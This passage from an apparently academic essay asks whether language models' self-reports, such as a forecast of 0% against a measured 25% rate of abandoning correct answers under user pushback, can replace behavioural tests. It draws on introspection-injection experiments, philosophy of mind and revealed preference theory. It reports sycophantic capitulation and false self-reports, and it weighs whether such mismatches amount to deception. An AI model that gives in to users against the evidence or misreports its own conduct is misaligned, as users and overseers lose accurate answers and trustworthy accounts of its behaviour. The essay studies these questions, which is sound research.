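Lindsey used a similar technique to test whether a model's report can depend on its internal state. He found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked what it detected. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

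Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It made no false claims in the control trials, so guessing cannot explain these successes. The injections also did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" is an unlikely explanation.

In one failed trial, the pattern for "ocean" affected a model's wording, but the model did not report detecting it. It answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the injection and identified the word, not its descriptions of what the injection felt like.

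In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own act therefore depended on its internal state, which is some evidence in favour of such accounts. But tampering with that state also led the model to accept an act it had not performed.

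Singh and colleagues questioned what the injection experiment shows. Every trial was either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without detecting that its activations had changed. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations.

Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, but Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. Both models also labelled trials with a strange prompt as injections. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened. The models seem to have been reacting to anomalies in general.

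This does not fully explain Lindsey's results. A general sense that something is odd would not by itself give a model the word "dust", which his criterion required. He also found that Claude models could name an injected word while correctly copying out an unrelated sentence, so they did not simply confuse the injection with text in the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original experiment does not show that models can introspect.

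Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. In one, the inputs were sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and the labels largely matched whether the act was wrong. A model could therefore predict most of the labels by judging the act, without any information about the activations used to calculate them. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

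For a model, noticing an injected word is also very different from knowing how often it gives in to users, because its activations may not contain that rate.

### What gives an internal finding its meaning

Kocielnik and colleagues could identify some activation directions as affecting reports and others as affecting play only because they had observed the questionnaires and the games. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretability in general depends on behavioural evidence. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, and act on it, without believing it.

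Suppose a probe separates statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false, and a user's wrong option moves to the "true" side after the user objects to the model's answer. The model may represent the option as correct, or it may only be accepting it for the rest of the conversation. The probe would give the same reading in both cases. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant between contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To tell belief from acceptance, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

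Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods. Researchers may need behaviour to interpret an internal measurement, but once interpreted, the measurement can separate causes that transcripts cannot. For a first example, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used Plunkett and colleagues' test, in which a model chooses for fictional characters and reports how it weighs each attribute. During training, Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before its reports became accurate. At an early stage, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report.

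Atkinson and colleagues used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity between them averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that choosing and reporting shared more of the network in the accurate reporters.

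In this experiment, a researcher could have found the inaccurate reporters more easily by comparing reports with choices than by using the internal measure. The measure is more useful for models whose reports are all accurate. An accurate report may match a model's choices because both have the same cause, or for some unrelated reason, and transcripts would not show which. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the unrelated reason may apply to accurate reporters with low similarity.

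The measure isn't ready for judging an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. It has also worked only for simple preferences that the researchers had instilled, and they needed the models' choices to check whether it worked.

For the model that forecasts 0%, a researcher could start a similar investigation by looking for the model's real rates in its activations. If a probe recovered them, and suppressing some other component changed the forecasts from 0% to roughly those rates, a consistent false report would be the best explanation. If the forecasts instead changed whenever the researcher altered what the network represents about AI assistants in general, that would favour a second-hand self-description. Invention would be the hardest to establish, because the researcher would have to show that the network contains no information about the rate, and a failed search could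 also mean that they looked in the wrong place.

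## How to defend a claim about method without a claim about minds

A researcher who can't tell an invented forecast from a consistently false one can still decide whether to use it in place of a test. Take the model that forecasts that it will abandon 0% of its correct chemistry answers. Suppose a researcher holds 400 conversations in which the model first answers correctly and a user then objects, and the model abandons 100 of the answers. Its rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 29%. The case against relying on the forecast has four premises:

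1. The forecast and the test both come from specified procedures that another researcher could repeat.
2. Both procedures concern the same conduct in the same configuration.
3. Over a stated range of conditions, their results differ by more than noise.
4. Someone who wants to know how often a model does something should not replace a count of it with a procedure whose results differ from that count by more than noise.

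It follows that, over that range, nobody should use the self-report in place of the measurement.

None of the four premises mentions a belief, an intention or any other inner state. People can accept all four whether they think language models have rich inner lives or only repeat patterns. The conclusion is a methodological claim about what a measuring procedure shows and what people may use it for. It is not a metaphysical claim about what the model is or has, such as real values or a self.

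The fourth premise needs a qualification, because with enough trials almost any forecast differs from the measured rate by more than noise. If a model forecasts 25% and a researcher measures 26% in 40,000 conversations, the difference is more than four times the standard error, but few customers would mind. So the difference must also be larger than the user of the forecast can accept.

The same reasoning can support a self-report. GPT-5.5 denied that it would misuse tools, and it never misused one in the conditions that Blandfort and Pawar scored. In those conditions, relying on its denial would have led to the same conclusion as running the test.

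### Behaviourism about methods and about meanings

Psychologists in the early twentieth century also tried to do research without claims about minds, and many of them went further than this argument requires. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish several versions of behaviourism. Methodological behaviourism, which John Watson defended, is a rule for research: psychologists should study what organisms do and leave mental states out of their theories. Logical behaviourism, which Dietrich and List associate with the Vienna Circle and Gilbert Ryle, is a theory of what mental words mean. On this theory, saying that people believe it will rain describes how they would act in various situations, for example by taking an umbrella, rather than an inner state.

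If logical behaviourism were true, the pushback result would be a result about the model's mind, because valuing accuracy would consist in behaving in certain ways. The four premises don't depend on that theory of meaning. They have more in common with methodological behaviourism, but still not much. Methodological behaviourists hold that mentioning mental states adds nothing to what psychology can understand about the sources of behaviour. The premises include no claim about those sources, so a researcher who accepts them can still look for the sources in the model's activations.

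Friedman and Duede's proposal fits better. They want to answer questions about trust and deployment by observing models in varied conversations, while largely setting aside whether models have mental states in the traditional sense. Researchers would vary the weights, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and conversation history. But Friedman and Duede count every conversational move as behaviour, so they put a self-report in the same category as giving in to a user. They also hope to answer much larger questions than could be answered from a single mismatch, including what people might owe to language models.

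### Dennett's neutral record of what people say

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described heterophenomenology, his method for studying consciousness without first deciding whether the subjects are conscious. Researchers record what subjects say, interpret it as a set of claims, and treat those claims as an account of how things seem to the subject. Similarly, readers of a novel work out what is true in the story without believing that the characters exist. Whether anything in the brain matches the subject's account is a separate question.

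This neutrality lets a researcher record that a model forecast 0% without accepting the forecast or dismissing it as noise. However, Dennett gives subjects final authority on how things seem to them. A forecast about pushback concerns replies that anyone can count, so that authority doesn't cover it.

Dennett also interprets what subjects say by treating them as agents with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. A sceptic about language models might refuse to take even this stance. Researchers do not need it to compare 0% with 25%, because they asked for a percentage and only have to read the number.

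### Choices that reveal preferences

Economists have long argued about how to describe choices without describing minds. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the dispute to 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to base economics on observable choices alone, without unobservable things such as utility. Researchers have since applied the vocabulary of revealed preference to language models. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, calculated "revealed" rankings of values from choices in dilemmas.

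Dietrich and List separate a thesis about evidence from a thesis about what exists. The first is that choices are the only admissible evidence in economics. The second is that preferences in economics are nothing more than patterns of choice. The first does not imply the second, because evidence can support claims about things other than itself. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots to develop theories about how people lived.

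Amartya Sen examined the link between choice and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In a later example of his, which Dietrich and List retell, a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home politely chooses the medium one of three. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the smaller of the remaining two. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices, and the choices don't show whether the guest is following a rule of politeness or has complicated preferences about eating apples in company. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* argues from a similar example, in which a guest may take no apple rather than the last one, that consistency between choices is a poor test of rationality if it ignores motives.

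In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders were right to want testable theories but wrong to think this ruled out mentioning subjective states. Thoma observes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers of decision theory also take preferences to be mental states that cannot be reduced to choice.

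*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) offers a compromise. Thoma accepts that economists need to know some of an agent's mental states, particularly beliefs, to describe the options the agent is choosing between, but she holds that preference itself can still be behavioural. Beck illustrates the need to know beliefs with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An economist who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will probably predict Sam's future choices badly.

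Thoma proposes that the description of an option include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the agent's motives respond to, so the economist would still be relying on information about motives.

The argument about self-reports doesn't depend on this dispute as long as the conduct is an event that researchers can count. The model abandoned a correct answer whatever it represented about the user, just as Sam ate wasabi whatever Sam believed. Researchers can also specify the model's situation by its exact input text, which is impossible with a dinner guest. But the dispute matters again once someone claims that the abandoned answers reveal a preference for agreement over accuracy. Just as Sam's spoonful doesn't show a taste for wasabi, the abandoned answers wouldn't show that preference if the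 model had come to represent the user's option as correct.

### Whether a test needs something real to measure

Psychologists who design tests have a related disagreement about what makes a test valid. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea of construct validity, in which researchers gather evidence for an interpretation of a test's scores, for instance by checking whether the scores relate to other measurements as a theory predicts. Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004. As Lin (2027) summarises it in *From Prompts to Constructs*, the attribute being measured must exist in whatever is taking the test, and changes in the attribute must cause changes in the score.

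Lin applies this to a model that agrees with the statement "I worry about the future". Human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that a threat could harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. Good reliability statistics for the questionnaire would not establish that either.

The pushback test easily meets the stricter standard if the researcher claims to measure only how often the model abandons correct answers. That attribute exists under any theory of models, and changes in it change the score. But if the researcher calls the result a measure of honesty, the standard requires honesty to exist in the model and to affect the score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends choosing cautious names for what a test measures and avoiding language that likens the model to a person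 unless the evidence justifies it.

Suppose the network stores one description of the Assistant, and that description shapes both its forecasts and its conduct. The forecasts could then closely match the real rates even though the rates have no influence on them. Such forecasts would fail the causal condition, so they would not be a valid measure of the rates by the stricter standard, but a developer could still use them to predict behaviour. The fourth premise is only about whether self-reports can stand in for a measurement, which does not require them to be valid measurements.

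The comparison with the debate between psychologists is also imperfect because psychologists mostly want to measure attributes that nobody can count directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. In the pushback case, one of the two procedures counts the conduct itself.

### Objections about targets, meanings and dispositions

Two instruments can disagree only if they have the same target. The second premise is about what the question asks and what the test counts, and anyone can check both in the prompt and the scoring rules. A critic may object that a model's answer is not a reading of its pushback rate, so calling the difference a mismatch assumes something the researcher should have proved. But if the answer has no connection with the rate, that is another reason not to substitute the answer for the test. The critic does have a point when the question is vague. For example, "Do you stand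 by your answers?" doesn't specify the conduct that the test counts, so the second premise would be false.

Someone also has to interpret "0%" before comparing it with anything, but they can do so without assuming a mind behind it, because words have public meanings. That is why a forecast from an automated weather service can be wrong although the service believes nothing. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield, whom Dietrich and List quote, wanted to show that speakers have no "ideas" and that "the noise is sufficient", but the argument here doesn't require so strong a claim.

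Some failures don't depend on what the answer means. If a model gives the same percentage for every subject, no interpretation of that percentage can yield different rates for chemistry and law. Interpretation matters much more for "I value honesty", which could be a forecast or an avowal. The four premises apply only if a reader takes it as a forecast and specifies the conduct it covers.

The word "disposition" is also open to dispute. Philosophers disagree about whether fragility is a real property of a glass or whether "fragile" only summarises when glasses break. The premises don't depend on the answer because they use rates, which are numbers of events divided by numbers of trials. A developer who relies on the 25% next week must still assume that the same configuration will behave in roughly the same way. A factory that tests one light bulb in every hundred makes a similar assumption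 about the other 99 without needing a theory of dispositions.

A harder problem is that the boundary between dispositions and mental states may be unclear. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions that link inputs to outputs. If that is right, anyone who grants that a model has a stable and complex pattern of responses may already have granted that it has what functionalists mean by a mental state. The premises would still be true, but their neutrality would matter less, because a full enough description of the model's behaviour would settle some questions about its mind.

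### Is this behaviourism in disguise?

Behaviour is the standard in the pushback case because the question is about behaviour. If the question were whether a model represents the user's option as true, or whether it feels anything, a count of abandoned answers would not take priority over other evidence. Dietrich and List criticise the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer for accepting only choices as evidence. They argue that the evidence available to a science can grow, as it did when microscopes improved, and that verbal reports and brain data could be relevant to economics. The four premises don't limit what counts as evidence either.

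Starting with behaviour can help researchers find inner mechanisms. Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid disturbing one another, and researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that such broad signals resemble communication, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

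Defining a value as a pattern in how a model trades one good against another is a convention for reporting test results. The definition would be logical behaviourism if it were a theory of what "value" means everywhere, but the convention claims much less. Beck makes a similar allowance for economists who define preference as a pattern of choice in their economic models. Such an economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind, as long as she keeps the technical and everyday uses apart.

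### Is the conclusion too thin?

A conclusion that mentions only procedures is useful in practice, because asking a model about its behaviour takes so much less work than testing it that developers will be tempted to rely on self-reports. But the conclusion doesn't explain why the model forecasts 0%, and it applies only to the range that the researcher tested.

Critics have similarly complained that revealed preference theory explains nothing, because it amounts to saying "she chose it because she chose it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that such complaints assume a mistaken view of explanation. On a unificationist view, roughly, a theory explains by fitting many facts into a few patterns. One difference between a forecast and a test unifies almost nothing, so this defence hardly supports treating a mismatch as an explanation. A mismatch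 is better understood as a fact that needs explaining. It can still be a reason not to use the forecast, just as a faulty fuel gauge is a reason to check the tank before anyone knows what is wrong with the gauge.

The limited range is a more serious weakness. Beck discusses an example from Thoma in which a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days could conclude that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion would fit every observation but wrongly predict coffee on the day of the meeting. Beck uses the example to argue that economists should make claims about the mechanisms behind choices, because these rule out some explanations that past choices leave open.

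The same is true of a chemistry test. To predict what the model will do with an angry customer, a researcher needs another test or a premise about what produces the behaviour. Such a premise may well be worth having, but the researcher has to defend it with separate evidence.

### When several measures agree

Agreement between measures, by contrast, gives some reason to accept an inner state. Dietrich and List argue that scientists should provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists accept electrons on this basis. The best theories of economic decisions include preferences and beliefs, so on this view economists should accept these as real too.

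Someone could extend this reasoning to a language model whose stated priorities, advice and refusals all agree, as Slama and colleagues found when users asked about donations. An inner ranking of the recipients might be the best explanation, and none of the four premises counts against it. But Dietrich and List's argument depends on a well-established theory that includes the state in question, and a few correlations within one kind of task don't yet amount to one.

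Measures can also agree because they all track something other than what researchers meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined attempts to infer general abilities from scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The statistical factors behind the scores often tracked the size of the model rather than an ability such as mathematical reasoning. Before concluding that a model has an inner value, a researcher would similarly have to rule out simpler reasons for the tests to agree, such as similar wording.

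A successful argument that a model has an inner state would give some support to a claim about minds, but it would not change the claim about method. A model could have a real preference between charities and report it accurately, and its predictions of how often it gives in to users could still be useless.

### From disagreement to deception

When a model's self-reports don't match its behaviour, people are often quick to claim that it is lying or has no values. In Lin's framework, a study needs more evidence the more ambitious its aim, from using a model as a tool to using it to explain human thought. Lin calls it a category error to support a claim about the model itself with evidence that only shows it works as a tool. For example, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on a set of stories that tested whether it could track a character's false belief, but 0% when the object in the story was on a box instead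 of in it. The high score accurately described GPT-4's performance on the first set of stories, but it did not support a claim that the model understood minds.

The first row of the table is the plain finding of disagreement. Every later claim needs a premise that this finding does not supply.

| Claim | Extra premise | How that premise could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The two procedures disagree | None beyond the first three | |
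| The report predicts behaviour poorly | The report also gets differences between conditions wrong | It is ten points too low everywhere but ranks the subjects correctly |
| The report contains nothing self-specific | It fits other models just as well, in a test that could have detected an advantage | The test has too few conditions, or all the models behave alike |
| The model lacks self-knowledge | Any information it had about its conduct would have reached the report | A trained habit replaces the information with a reassuring answer |
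| The model deceives | It has the information, and gives a false answer in order to mislead | It has no information about its rate |
| The model has no values | A theory of values rules out this much inconsistency | Having a value is compatible with often failing to act on it |

Whether self-reports that don't match behaviour are poor predictors depends on what the developer wants to predict. Reports that are ten points too low in every subject can still show which subject to fix first, so a developer would be wrong to discard them just because their levels are off.

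It is difficult to show that a report contains no self-specific information, because that means establishing an absence. Blandfort and Pawar's results, for example, don't rule out some self-specific information in the answers about pushback. The safer conclusion is that the study could detect little of it in the reports.

A researcher testing self-knowledge must also decide which kinds to count. A model that can predict its next answer may still have no information about how often it gives that answer. If it forecasts that rate badly, the researcher can say that the forecast did not reflect knowledge of the rate. Saying that the model has no self-knowledge is a broader claim, because it also covers the model's next answer, its uncertainty about a date and anything else it might be able to report.

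To deceive users about how often it gives in, a model needs some information about that rate, or at least about its habit of giving in. Evidence that it has no such information therefore counts against deception, so deception isn't just a more extreme case of lacking self-knowledge. Someone who accuses a model of deceiving also needs to explain what it means for a model to aim at misleading somebody, and needs evidence that this model does so. Black-box tests alone can't conclusively provide that evidence.

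The claim that a model has no values depends on even more theory. Friedman and Duede describe an account that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use to argue that language models have desires. On this account, a system desires something if it has enough of eight typical features. These include tending to act in ways it believes will bring the thing about, believing that the thing is good, taking pleasure when it seems to be the case, and having its attention drawn to information about it. The pushback test mainly provides evidence about the tendency to act, and a system could lack that tendency in one situation while having enough of the other features.

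If "value" means only a pattern in how a model trades one good against another, the claim that the model has no values is false. A model that abandons a quarter of its correct answers when users object is trading accuracy against agreement, and the test has measured how often it chooses agreement.
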